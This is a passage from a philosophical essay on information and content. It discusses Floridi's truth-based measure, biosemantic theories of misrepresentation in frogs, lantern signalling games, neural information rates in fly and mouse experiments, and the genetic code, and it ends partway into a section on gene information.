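For a consistent but false description, the distance is the share of its claims that are wrong. (Floridi gives it a minus sign, which squaring removes.) A census form makes six claims, two about each person. A form with one mistake has a distance of 1/6 and scores 0.97, and a form with three mistakes scores 0.75. For a true but vague sentence, the distance is the share of the 64 possibilities that it allows. If A is in fact female, "A is female" allows half of them and also scores 0.75. A tautology allows them all and scores 0. Floridi assigns a contradiction the maximum distance, so it also scores 0.

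Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, objects that this last score does not follow from the formula. In "A is female and A is not female", one of the two claims is true, which gives a distance of 1/2 and a score of 0.75. Floridi could answer that he meant the formula only for consistent falsehoods and handled contradictions with a separate condition, but then he has stipulated the result he wanted. Coghill's other objection is harder to answer. A form with all six claims wrong is consistent, yet it gets the score meant only for contradictions and tautologies. Someone who knew that every claim was wrong could recover the entire census from the form, just as one could recover the troops' route from a watcher who misread the lanterns every night.

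A less drastic way out is to distinguish information from informativeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer at an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false estimate "201" is much more informative to her than the true estimate "between 100 and 200". Floridi uses the distinction to allow for such cases. Lundgren uses it against him in *Does semantic information need to be truthful?* (2019), arguing that being informative depends on truth but being information does not. A contradiction can then have a lot of content without informing anyone. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, likewise think the paradox seems alarming only to someone who equates the two or assumes that it is always rational to follow a valid argument. Every sentence follows logically from a contradiction, but a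 person who finds a contradiction among her beliefs does not go on to believe everything.

Requiring information to be true also creates puzzles. One example is the sentence "This sentence is not information." If it is information, it must be true, so it is not information. If it is not information, it is true, and since it is also meaningful, it seems to be information. According to Lundgren, Thomas Macaulay Ferguson argued in 2015 that any definition of information therefore faces either puzzles of this sort or the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. If Lundgren's distinction works, a definition that does not require truth avoids both.

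Sentences that carry no information, at the other end of the scale, matter more for the information-processing thesis. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assigned zero information to "17 × 19 = 323" because it is true in every possibility. Their measure suits an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory and instantly knows every consequence of what she knows. By this measure, someone who multiplies 17 by 19 in her head gains nothing, although mental arithmetic is one of the clearest cases of processing in psychology. Carnap and Bar-Hillel granted that the sentence might carry much information for some people in another, psychological sense. Cognitive science needs that psychological sense, which their theory does not define.

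### Functions and lookalikes

Defining information as content that can be false would distinguish minds from car factories. A car door on its way to the assembly line correlates with many things, but it has no content that could be false. The definition is an improvement, however, only if someone can explain how a brain state comes to have content without assuming a mind that interprets it.

Most attempts to explain how information can be false begin with biological function. The heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped blood in the past. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. So a function, unlike a correlation, sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet.

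Dretske used this idea in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and avoids monarchs from then on. A state in its brain now controls this avoidance because that state indicated monarchs. On Dretske's account, the state has thereby acquired the function of indicating monarchs. When a harmless lookalike triggers it, the state fails to perform this function and misrepresents the lookalike as a monarch. One might object that the state really indicated an orange and black pattern, in which case it represents the lookalike correctly too.

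This difficulty is clearest in the case of the frog. A frog will snap at a small dark object moving across its field of view. In a pond this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet, and the frog snaps at that too. Something has gone wrong when a frog fills its stomach with pellets. The state that triggers the snap was false if it means "fly" or "food", but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", it was true and the frog was just unlucky.

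Millikan focuses on what uses the state rather than what causes it. In *Biosemantics* (1989) she argued that a state's content is the condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use the state to do their job in the way that led evolution to preserve them. Snapping at small dark things helped the frog's ancestors only when the things were food, so the state means something like "food there now" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

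Millikan's account does not require a signal to be right most of the time. Her example is beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, often when there is none. The other beavers dive anyway, and the signal has lasted because diving has occasionally saved them. This solves the problem of the fire alarm discussed earlier, which burnt toast set off far more often than fire did. On an account like hers, the alarm still means "fire" because it is there to warn of fires, and the alarms set off by burnt toast are false.

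The philosopher Karen Neander preferred the other reading of the frog. She pointed out that scientists explain how these animals detect prey by their sensitivity to size, shape and movement, and she took the content to be the properties that the detector has the function of responding to. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. An advantage of this view is that misperception occurs only when the visual system itself has gone wrong. But it explains less directly why snapping feeds frogs.

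In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea tries to settle such cases by starting from outcomes that a system produces reliably and that selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. On his account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves those outcomes. For the frog, this seems to favour food, since small dark things matter to the outcome only because they tend to be edible. The test is sensible, but its answer depends on which outcome one wants to explain. An explanation of how a frog aims its tongue may not need to mention food.

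Theories of this kind also face the complaint that they imply that representation is almost everywhere. *Information in Explaining Cognition* observes that on a view as liberal as Millikan's, even the state that makes an eye blink may represent a threat to the eye. Peter Schulte, whom the article discusses, would restrict perceptual representation to systems that keep track of the same feature through large changes in sensory input, as people do when they see a plate as round from any angle.

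The other complaint is that these accounts make meaning depend on history. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of a frog, the copy would have no ancestors and no past learning. On Millikan's account, nothing in it would mean anything, although it would snap at flies just as well as the original. She and Dretske accept this result. Shea's account softens it by allowing the copy to acquire functions once its behaviour begins to help it survive.

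### A code that nobody agreed on

Another account of content starts with two parties instead of one organism. David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*, and one of his examples was the lantern code of 1775. A sender sees which of two states holds, troops coming by land or troops coming by sea, and shows one lantern or two. The receiver sees only the lanterns and chooses one of two acts, guarding the road or guarding the shore. Both score 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

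Each player has four possible strategies. The sender can pair the signals with the states in either of two ways, or show the same signal whatever happens, and the receiver has the same options with acts. If the two routes are equally likely, the 16 combinations give these average scores:

| Sender | Receiver | Combinations | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different signal for each route | Responds to each signal with the act that suits | 2 | 1 |
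| A different signal for each route | Responds to each signal with the wrong act | 2 | 0 |
| At least one player ignores what he sees | Any strategy that fits this description | 12 | 1/2 |

The two combinations that score 1 use opposite codes. A single lantern means "by sea" in one of them, and nothing about a lantern makes either code better.

Lewis's players are rational and know what to expect of each other. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), showed that signalling requires much less. Suppose the sender keeps an urn for each route, with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two". The receiver keeps an urn for each signal, with a ball for "road" and a ball for "shore". They draw at random, and after each success, each player puts back the ball they drew and adds another of the same kind.

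Suppose the troops come by land on the first night, the sender shows one lantern, and the receiver happens to guard the road. The receiver will now guard the road with probability 2/3 when shown one lantern. If the troops next come by sea, showing one lantern will succeed with probability 1/3, and showing two with probability 1/2. Two lanterns are therefore more likely to get the next extra ball, and a code begins to form from the first night's chance success. Skyrms and several mathematicians proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states this process approaches a perfect code with probability 1. A nervous system or a population of animals could follow a rule like this without understanding anything.

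It is less clear whether these signals can be false. Skyrms describes a signal's content by how far it shifts the probability of each state. If the sender shows the wrong lanterns one night in ten, one lantern raises the probability of a land attack from 0.5 to 0.9 (a change of 0.85 bits) and lowers that of a sea attack from 0.5 to 0.1 (−2.32 bits). These figures are correct even on a night when he shows one lantern and the troops come by sea. Skyrms can call the signal misleading that night because it made the actual state less probable. But the signal still did not have the content "the troops are coming by land", just as a barometer reading does not have the content "it will rain".

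A signal can be false only if we add an explanation of why it persists. The players keep using one lantern because it leads the receiver to the road on nights when the troops come by land. Coming by land is therefore the condition for the signal's success, and one lantern is an error on a night when the troops come by sea. This gives the signal a function much like those in Millikan's theory. The game has the advantage of showing how that function develops draw by draw, but it does not offer a separate source of content.

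In the simple game, a single lantern could mean "They are coming by land" or "Guard the road". Each state has exactly one suitable act, so both readings fit the scores equally well. Lewis thought that the right reading depends on who has room to deliberate. The signal resembles a statement if the receiver weighs it against other things he knows, and an order if the sender has already decided what should be done. Perhaps the frog's state is also partly a statement, "food there", and partly an order, "snap".

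### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the enactivists who suspected that Gibson's idea of "pick-up" tacitly assumed content, think all these attempts fail. Their argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), which they call the hard problem of content, is roughly as follows.

1. A scientific explanation of content can use only things that science recognises and that do not already have content.
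2. Where there are no language users, the only information that meets this standard is covariation, as between tree rings and the age of a tree.
3. Covariation is not content. Content requires conditions under which it is true or accurate, and tree rings do not claim anything about the tree.
4. Biological function does not turn covariation into content.
5. Basic minds, including those of frogs and much of human perception, therefore do not process content. Content appears only with language and shared social practices.

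Almost everyone in the dispute accepts the third step. Piccinini and Scarantino do, since they distinguish natural information from representation. They also say they are not trying to explain how representation arises. Their case for false information shows that scientists use the notion. Hutto and Myin could agree and conclude that scientists rely on a notion they can't justify.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth step. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution has directed the frog's behaviour at flies, so that its snap has a target and can miss, but they deny that this makes anything in the frog true or false. Saying that something is a fly presents it as a fly rather than as a small dark moving thing. Natural selection can't distinguish between these descriptions in a pond where the same objects fit both, because a frog that catches a fly also catches a small dark moving thing.

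Marcin Miłkowski replied in 2015 that the problem had been solved long ago. He too accepts that covariation is not content, but says that the theories worth discussing never claimed it was. By the 1980s, Millikan and Dretske had added functions, which set conditions under which a state is accurate or inaccurate. Miłkowski therefore rejects the fourth step, as Millikan and Shea must. He also rejects the second step if it means that naturalists have only covariation to work with.

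He adds that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard. They let social practices give content to words, but those practices consist of organisms with histories that respond to one another. It is hard to see why facts of this kind could give content to language but not to perception. Hutto and his colleagues answer that public practices add shared norms by which people correct one another. That is a real difference, but correction by others looks like one more way for a signal to acquire a standard, and they would need a further argument to show that it is the only way.

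The two sides disagree about whether failing at a function can amount to being false. A heart that stops pumping fails, but nobody calls it false. The frog's state differs because its success depends on something else, the object in front of the frog, and we can say in advance what that object must be like for the snap to succeed. This is close to what people mean by an accuracy condition. If content requires no more than that, Miłkowski is right and the fourth step is false.

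Hutto and Myin have a stronger case if content has to be more specific. The defenders of function still disagree, after decades, about whether the frog's state means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", and facts about selection have not settled it. This may not matter much for frogs, since both readings predict the same snap. It matters for the shopper, who remembered eggs rather than something oval in a carton. A psychologist can't describe the shopper's mistake without choosing between "eggs" and "something oval in a carton".

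## What a receiver can use

On Millikan's account, the meaning of a state in a frog's brain depends on the mechanisms that use it. The amount of information in a signal may also depend on its users. Neuroscientists often publish such amounts. For example, they report that H1, a nerve cell in the blowfly's visual system, transmits 81 bits per second. Researchers who scan human brains report finding information about pictures or decisions in particular areas. These claims rest on correlations between brain activity and something else, and many such correlations may make no difference to the animal.

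### Bright, dusk and dark

Rathkopf, in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, imagines a nocturnal animal with a very simple nervous system. Its surroundings are bright half the time, dusky a quarter of the time and dark a quarter of the time. A sensory neuron has three states, α, β and γ, which match bright, dusk and dark without error. A motor neuron responds to the sensory neuron and controls whether the animal moves. Because the sensory neuron's state always settles what the light is like, the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the light:

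1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits

Now suppose that the motor neuron responds the same way to β and γ. The animal can still behave differently in bright light, but it can't treat dusk differently from darkness. As far as its behaviour is concerned, the sensory neuron has only two states, each occurring half the time, so only 1 bit gets through.

Rathkopf prefers to say that the sensory neuron transmits 1 bit, rather than that it carries 1.5 bits and half a bit is wasted, because he thinks neuroscientists who credit a neuron with transmitting information mean information that the animal can use. He calls the leftover correlation idle. It is real, since the light causes the difference between β and γ, but no mechanism exploits it. Similarly, a person's hair moves with the wind, but nothing in the person's nervous system has the function of using this movement. Fine hairs on a cricket's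 legs also move with the air, but this correlation is not idle, because the cricket's neurons use the movement to detect predators.

Both figures are correct, since Shannon's mathematics gives 1.5 bits of mutual information between the light and the sensory neuron and 1 bit between the light and the motor neuron. Rathkopf is still right that the 1-bit figure is the one that explains what the animal does, and nobody could discover it by recording from the sensory neuron alone.

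### Counting bits in a fly

Real neurons do not have three labelled states. In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues explain how to calculate an information figure for H1, a fly neuron that helps to control flight. H1 produces more spikes (brief electrical pulses) when the scene moves horizontally inwards and fewer when it moves outwards, and vertical movement has no effect on it. The researchers held a fly still in front of a screen showing vertical stripes that drifted left and right at random. They cut the recording into bins of 3 milliseconds and noted whether each bin contained a spike. Ten bins in a row make a "word" lasting 30 milliseconds, about as long as a fly takes to respond to what it sees.

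The frequencies of the different words over a long stretch of random movement give the total entropy of the spikes. The researchers then showed the fly exactly the same movement again and again. The words at any given moment still varied somewhat from one showing to the next, and since the movement was identical, this variation could not be about the movement. Its entropy is the noise entropy, which they subtracted:

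information rate = total entropy − noise entropy ≈ 157 − 79 = 78 bits per second

About half of the variability in H1's spikes is therefore related to what the fly sees. Neuroscientists call this fraction the coding efficiency. Rathkopf's *What kind of information is brain information?* reproduces comparable figures for other animals from a 1999 review.

| Neuron | Bits per second | Coding efficiency |
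|---|---|---|
| Frog, hearing | 133 | 90% |
| Cricket, sensory neuron | 294 | 50% |
| Electric fish, sensory neuron | 200 | 50% |
| Blowfly, H1 | 78 | about 50% |

The figure for H1 changes with the experiment. *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* reports 75 bits per second, and Strong and colleagues got up to 90 when they timed the spikes more finely. In *Real time encoding of motion*, which used more natural movement, a 30-millisecond stretch of spikes contained about 2 bits when the researchers used a single 30-millisecond bin, and about 5 bits when they timed each spike to the nearest millisecond. As in the example of the three-state animal, a receiver that registers only how many spikes arrive in 30 milliseconds can get at most 2 of the 5 bits.

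In *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, a single spike from H1 carried 1.53 bits, and H1 fired 37 times a second. If each spike contributed independently, the spikes would carry about 56 bits per second, but the measured total was 75. The other 19 depend on how the spikes are arranged, so only a receiver sensitive to that arrangement can use them.

### Why the stimulus has to be the right one

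Strong and colleagues describe their method as free from assumptions about which features of the spikes or of the stimulus matter most. In one respect it is, since they could calculate the rate without knowing how H1's spikes encode movement. But they had to choose what to show the fly. If they had moved horizontal stripes up and down, the rate would have been close to zero, and all of H1's activity would have counted as noise. They acknowledge in a note that the results "obviously depend on stimulus conditions".

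Rathkopf argues that the choice of stimulus commits the experimenter to a view of the neuron's function. Calling the leftover variation "noise" assumes that the neuron's function is to respond to stimuli of this kind. If it had a different function, the experiment would need different stimuli, and some of the "noise" might be signal.

The assumption has good support for H1. Experiments that damaged the cell showed that it tracks horizontal movement, and it connects to cells that control left and right turns in flight. Each side of the brain has only one H1, and no other visual neuron contributes to turning so directly. So when a fly steers accurately, researchers can be fairly confident that it is using H1's signals.

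Few neurons have such a clear role. When a neuron's role is unknown, neuroscientists sometimes search for the stimulus that produces the highest bit rate and conclude that the neuron is there to detect it. Rathkopf points out that this assumes evolution has maximised information, when it may have maximised information per unit of energy. The method also becomes circular if someone then cites the high bit rate as evidence that the neuron is well suited to its job. The anatomy of a cell's connections and the effects of damaging the cell provide evidence that doesn't depend on bit rate, which is why H1 makes a better case than most.

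Rathkopf somewhat overstates how far the published figures already take the receiver into account. The experimenters assumed a function for H1, but they did not measure which differences between its spike patterns affect the next cells. The 78 bits include every difference in timing down to 3 milliseconds, whether or not anything downstream responds to it. In the example of the three-state animal, this figure corresponds to the 1.5 bits, not the 1 bit. As Rathkopf notes, flies correct their course very quickly and precisely, so they may well use much of the information, but the experiment gives only an upper limit on how much.

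### Relative to a mechanism

In 2009, the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam Philip King wrote that the information a signal communicates depends on what the receiver already knows. This may make the amount of information seem a matter of opinion, and they called the subjectivity "deeply unsettling". Rathkopf illustrates their worry with a politician who picks one of four prepared speeches at random for each event. The speechwriter gets exactly 2 bits when she recognises the speech, but the audience, who have never heard any of the four, get far more.

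Rathkopf thinks this worry comes from picturing every receiver as a person with expectations. The motor neuron in the three-state animal has no expectations. It responds the same way to β and γ because of how it is built, and a physiologist could confirm this by experiment. The 1 bit is relative to the neuron but still objective, just as whether a key opens a door depends on the lock and not on anyone's opinion of it.

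On his definition, a signal conveys information if it correlates with something that matters biologically to the organism and the organism has a mechanism whose function is to exploit that correlation. This is the first sense of "information" so far that excludes tree rings and car factories without requiring the signal to have content that could be false. No part of a tree has the function of exploiting the correlation between its rings and its age. In this sense of "information", to call cognition information processing is to make the substantial claim that cognition consists in the work of mechanisms that exist to exploit correlations. But that description also fits many things that few people would call cognition, such as the work of the pancreatic cells that release insulin when blood sugar rises.

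This kind of objectivity depends on good evidence about what the neuron does. Rathkopf accepts that where a neuron's role is unclear, the facts will not determine which experiment is the right one, and that where a neuron has several roles at once, there may be no single final estimate. Most neurons in the human cortex are probably like this. His argument shows that bit rates can be objective, and H1 is a convincing example, but careful measurement alone does not make a bit rate objective when the neuron's function is unknown.

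### Whether a single neuron has content

We can know a signal's bit rate without knowing what the bits are about. In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that individual neurons have little or no content of the kind found in a factual report or an instruction. She started from sender–receiver models like the lantern game and asked what a receiver must be like for its signals to have meaning. In her view, it must be competent, meaning it can use the signals to get something it needs from its surroundings, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds.

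A neuron does poorly on both counts. It deals only with the chemicals that reach it from other cells, never directly with the outside world, and it has little flexibility in how it responds to them. An animal's behaviour usually depends on very many neurons, each making a small contribution. Rathkopf summarises the result as a dilemma. Either a neuron's signals are too loosely connected with the outside world to have content of their own, or the connection is so rigid that we need only say that one event causes another. Cao thought that larger groups of neurons did not do much better. In passages quoted in *Evolving Enactivism*, she held that parts of the brain could receive only "vanishingly little" content, and that the whole organism is the clearest case of a user of meaningful information.

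The argument depends heavily on the demand for flexibility. H1 is connected fairly directly to both the visual scene and the fly's turning, so it might seem to escape the first half of the dilemma, but its effect on the flight muscles looks rigid. A supporter of Millikan could reply that the frog's snap is rigid too, yet the state behind it can be false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Anyone who accepts Cao's requirement should therefore also doubt that the frog's state has content. Those who think a function is enough for content have less reason to accept the requirement.

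Rathkopf agrees that single neurons lack content, but he thinks their bit rates are still relevant to meaning. A channel is worth maintaining only if what passes through it relates to something in the world and can guide action. He therefore thinks that evolution favoured efficient neurons because they help the whole brain represent more with a limited number of cells. Similarly, a single "r" has no meaning on its own, but a writer with only five different letters would need much longer words. This plausibly explains why bit rates matter in a brain that represents things. It does not show that every bit rate requires representation, because one can explain how H1's signals help a fly steer without deciding whether anything in the fly is true or false.

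### The experimenter and the cortex

The same concern about receivers applies to brain scans, with more practical consequences. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) points out that neuroscientists often announce that they have found "the neural representation" of something when they have shown only that they themselves can work out, from recorded activity, what a person was looking at. The experimenter is the receiver in such studies, but a theory of the brain needs to treat the cortex as the receiver and show whether other parts of the brain can use the activity.

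Their simplest example is a thermostat in which a temperature gauge controls a heater through a wire. In the usual design, the heater is on while current flows. But an engineer could build a heater that switches on or off with each pulse of current, so that the same pulse would have opposite effects depending on whether the heater was already on. Another heater might be unaffected by a steady current and respond only to the precise timing of pulses. Somebody who measured the current perfectly but knew nothing about the heater could not tell which features of the current mattered.

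Encryption is a clearer example. De-Wit and colleagues describe a sender who gives the receiver a copy of some random noise, then combines that noise with a message. In the lantern code, the rebels could do this by tossing a coin for each night in advance and reversing the code whenever it came up heads. One lantern would then be equally likely whichever way the troops were going, so the mutual information between the lanterns and the route would be zero, and a British officer who saw the lanterns would learn nothing about the route. A watcher with the list of coin tosses could work out the route from the same lanterns, and would gain 1 bit if both routes were equally likely.

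De-Wit and colleagues conclude that a signal is information only if it is a "difference that makes a difference to a receiver", adapting a phrase attributed to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. They also say that no information is objective. Their disagreement with Rathkopf on this point is mostly about the word "objective". Whether the watcher has the list of tosses is a matter of fact, and so is whether one brain area responds to the timing of spikes in another. De-Wit and colleagues want neuroscientists to find out facts of this kind.

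### What a scanner can decode

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures the changes in blood flow that accompany the activity of neurons in each one. A typical voxel in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, contains about 40,000 neurons. Some of these respond most to vertical lines and others to horizontal or slanting ones, so researchers used to assume that every voxel would respond equally to all orientations. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong found that many voxels have a slight bias toward certain orientations. They trained a program to combine these biases across the area, and it could then identify the orientation of the lines a person was seeing.

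This shows that the information is available to a program that can sample the whole area. But the neurons at the next stage of visual processing each receive input from only a small patch of that area, so it is doubtful that any of them could combine signals as the program does. Some later area might, but successful decoding doesn't show that one does.

Decoding can also fail when the brain has the information. Julien Dubois and colleagues could not tell from fMRI patterns which face a monkey was seeing, even though individual neurons in the same area fired differently to different faces. Neurons with different preferences were probably too evenly mixed for any voxel to show a bias. A failure to decode is therefore weak evidence that an area lacks the information.

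Maps in the brain look more informative than they are. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex, so an experimenter can often tell where an object is by looking at which part of the cortex is active. But a neuron elsewhere in the brain cannot detect that two others lie side by side. De-Wit and colleagues mention a patient known as DF, who was severely impaired at judging where objects were in relation to one another, even though researchers could reconstruct these maps from her brain. Another patient, AG, could not see in a large part of the visual field, yet had maps that looked roughly normal. The arrangement of the neurons may keep connections short without itself conveying information.

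None of this matters when the experimenter is the intended receiver. For example, a doctor who uses a scanner to find out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious needs only a reliable sign. But it would be a mistake to assume that the patient's brain also uses that sign as a signal.

### From presence to use

One way to look for evidence that the brain uses the information a decoder finds is to compare the decoder's mistakes with the person's. Mark Williams and colleagues found that they could decode the category of a shape from several brain areas. In one of these, the lateral occipital cortex, the decoder tended to make errors on the same trials as the person. Its errors in earlier visual areas showed no such relation. This suggests that people's judgements depended on activity in the lateral occipital cortex, or on something closely related to it.

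*MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) presents software that quantifies this idea as intersection information, the part of the information in neural activity that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. A neuron could carry information about both a tone and the mouse's response without carrying any intersection information. For example, it might respond partly to the tone and partly to a habit of licking left that is unrelated to the tone.

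Lorenz and colleagues applied the measure to mice that had to tell tones apart. In single neurons of the auditory cortex, intersection information was about 90% of the information about the tone. The proportion was lower in larger groups of neurons. Based on the information about the tone alone, about 23 neurons would have been enough to account for the mice's performance. When the researchers counted only the part of that information that appeared in the mice's choices, the estimate rose to about 34 neurons.

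The same software can estimate what information passes between brain areas. In scalp recordings from people looking for faces in partly hidden pictures, the two sides of the brain appeared to influence each other in both directions. When Lorenz and colleagues looked only at information about how visible each eye of the face was, they found that information about the left eye went from the right side of the brain to the left, and information about the right eye went the other way.

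These measures improve on asking whether activity correlates with a stimulus, but they are still calculated from correlations. Suppose two neurons always fire together when a tone is high, but only one of them influences the mouse's response. Both have the same intersection information, yet silencing the neuron with no influence would not change the response. Activity may also reflect a choice because later areas send signals back after the animal has begun to decide. To separate causes of the choice from its by-products, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* recorded choice-related signals in four monkeys before and after inactivating the area being recorded.

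Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, using stimulation to create activity and then looking for its effects. In a study that de-Wit and colleagues single out for praise, Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues found that inducing high-frequency activity in the primary visual cortex increased activity in a later visual area, and that inducing low-frequency activity in the later area increased activity in the earlier one. The study identified both the areas involved and the feature of the signal that affects the receiver.

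Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, identified neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice that respond to illusory edges, like those people see when notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. When they activated these neurons with light while showing the mouse nothing, the surrounding neurons took on the pattern that the illusion normally produces, so the surrounding neurons were receivers of the signal.

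In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) used light to activate neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice that preferred lines of the same orientation, and recorded from later visual areas. A decoder trained on responses to real striped patterns picked the matching orientation on 27.1% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. The effect is small but statistically reliable, and it shows that a difference in one area can produce a corresponding difference in others. However, the experimenters did the decoding. The mice did not have to use the signal, so the study doesn't show that they could.

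### Silencing the touch cortex of a mouse

In *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026) combined decoding, silencing and behaviour in the same mice. They trained the mice to report whether a brief push had moved one whisker on the right side of the face. A mouse licked a spout on its right for "yes" or one on its left for "no", and got a drop of water if it was correct. The push varied in strength, and on some trials there was none.

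Signals from the right whiskers go to the left touch cortex and, by a separate route, to the left superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to turn an animal towards things. The researchers recorded from 423 neurons in the touch cortex and 778 in the colliculus. Using activity from the first tenth of a second after a weak push, a decoder could detect whether there had been a push with an accuracy of 78% for the cortex and 80% for the colliculus. It could also predict the mouse's answer about equally well from either area. Going by decoding alone, both areas had the information the mouse needed, and neither had clearly more of it.

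Nam and colleagues then used light to silence the left touch cortex on randomly chosen trials. The mice needed a stronger push before they said "yes" half the time. This looks like proof that they had been using the cortex's information about the push, but a mouse can miss weak pushes for two different reasons. The researchers separated these by fitting a curve to the answers:

log odds of "yes" = bias + sensitivity × strength of push

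Suppose that the bias is −2 and the sensitivity is 0.5. The mouse then says "yes" to half of the pushes at a strength of 4, and on 12% of trials without a push (false alarms). If the bias falls by 1.14, the median change in the experiment, the threshold rises to about 6.3 and false alarms drop to 4%. A fall in sensitivity to 0.32 would raise the threshold by about the same amount but leave false alarms at 12%. In the experiment, false alarms dropped and there was no reliable change in sensitivity, so the mice had become more reluctant to say "yes", whether or not anything had touched them.

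Silencing other areas supported this reading.

| Area silenced | Threshold | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Left touch cortex | Higher | Towards "no" |
| Right touch cortex | Lower | Towards "yes" |
| Both touch cortices | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Left colliculus | Higher | Towards "no" |
| Right colliculus | Lower | Towards "yes" |
| Both colliculi | No reliable change | No reliable change |

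Silencing the right touch cortex had a noticeable effect, even though the whisker's signals go to the left, and silencing both sides did less harm than silencing the left alone. Neither result would be expected if the mice had depended on the touch cortex to detect the push. Silencing both sides did reduce sensitivity slightly, so the cortex seems to contribute when a push is hard to detect.

The researchers also checked whether the mice were just less able to lick to one side. They trained another group to lick left for "yes", and silencing the left touch cortex still made "yes" less common. The result for the colliculus is less clear, because silencing it slowed some licks, so part of its effect is probably on movement.

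Finally, Nam and colleagues trained decoders on normal trials and tested them on trials with the left touch cortex silenced. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the decoder had to identify | Cortex, normal | Cortex, silenced | Colliculus, normal | Colliculus, with cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a push | 74% | 50% | 71% | 66% |
| Which answer the mouse gave | 72% | 51% | 75% | 79% |

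It is not surprising that nothing could be decoded from a silenced area, because the light had removed more than 90% of its spontaneous activity. The colliculus results are more informative, because its activity still predicted the mouse's answers when the cortex was inactive. In a further experiment, damage to the colliculus made the mice worse at the task, and also silencing the touch cortex did not make them any worse. Together these results are good evidence that the cortex affects this task through the colliculus. They don't show that the colliculus holds a record of the push which the mouse then consults, because it also contains neurons that prepare movements, and some of the activity that predicts a lick may be preparation for it.

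The experiment also exposes a weakness in the phrase "a difference that makes a difference". Activity in the left touch cortex makes a difference to a receiver, since silencing it changes what the colliculus and the mouse do. But silencing mostly shifted the balance between "yes" and "no", by about the same amount whether or not the whisker had moved. A signal can therefore carry information about a touch and affect what the animal does without the animal using it as information about the touch. To establish that kind of use, an experimenter has to show that the effect depends on the part of the activity that varies with the touch.

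## Information in genes and cells

Biologists can follow the steps from a gene to a protein molecule by molecule, while no one can trace every step from a mouse's touch cortex to its lick. Yet biologists have still argued about whether "information" describes anything in the steps from gene to protein. Many biologists describe living things much as cognitive scientists describe minds. In *Broken Symmetries, Information and Emergence*, Menon and Sinha (2025) treat the key questions of evolutionary biology, ecology, developmental biology and neuroscience as questions about how organisms receive, store, transmit and process information.

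### What the word adds to the chemistry

DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called bases and written A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into a similar chain, RNA, and then works along the RNA three bases at a time. Each group of three, or codon, determines which of 20 amino acids the cell adds next to the growing protein. When the codon is CAC, for example, the cell adds histidine. Biologists call these steps transcription and translation, and the pairing of codons with amino acids the genetic code.

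In 1997 the philosophers Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge objected that informational terms do not alter the chemical nature of genetic processes. They saw no coder or transmitter in a cell, and thought genetic copying had too little noise for information theory, which is based on probability, to apply. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith replied in *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000) that molecules can carry a message as well as sound waves can, and that printing conveys information although it is almost noiseless. If the four DNA bases are equally likely, each carries 2 bits. He said the coder was natural selection, which had produced the existing sequences out of many possible ones.

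Saying that genes contain bits adds little, since any varied chain of molecules contains some. Calling the genetic system a code is a stronger claim, because it implies that codons could have been paired with different amino acids under the same laws of chemistry. Changing the molecules that match codons to amino acids would change the code, just as the rebels could have used one lantern for "by sea". Maynard Smith found the same arbitrariness in how cells switch genes on. In bacteria, the sugar lactose switches on the genes for digesting lactose by changing the shape of a protein that otherwise blocks them. The sugar and the DNA attach to different parts of the protein, so in principle a different sugar could have switched on the same genes. The genetic code may not be fully arbitrary, because direct chemical attraction probably matched some codons to their amino acids early in the history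 of life.

The idea of a code also helped researchers discover how cells make proteins. If a cell reads bases in threes, one extra base should shift every triplet after it. CAC CAC CAC gives histidine three times, but with a G in front it becomes GCA CCA CCA, which gives alanine and then proline twice. Such reasoning helped Francis Crick and his colleagues work out the triplet code in 1961. Crick's earlier idea about how the code avoids misreadings came from the same analogy, but it was wrong.

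### The malnourished baby

A gene for achondroplasia, a type of dwarfism, carries natural information about adult form, because people with the gene have short arms and legs. Maynard Smith conceded that a baby's diet carries natural information too, because a malnourished baby will be underweight.

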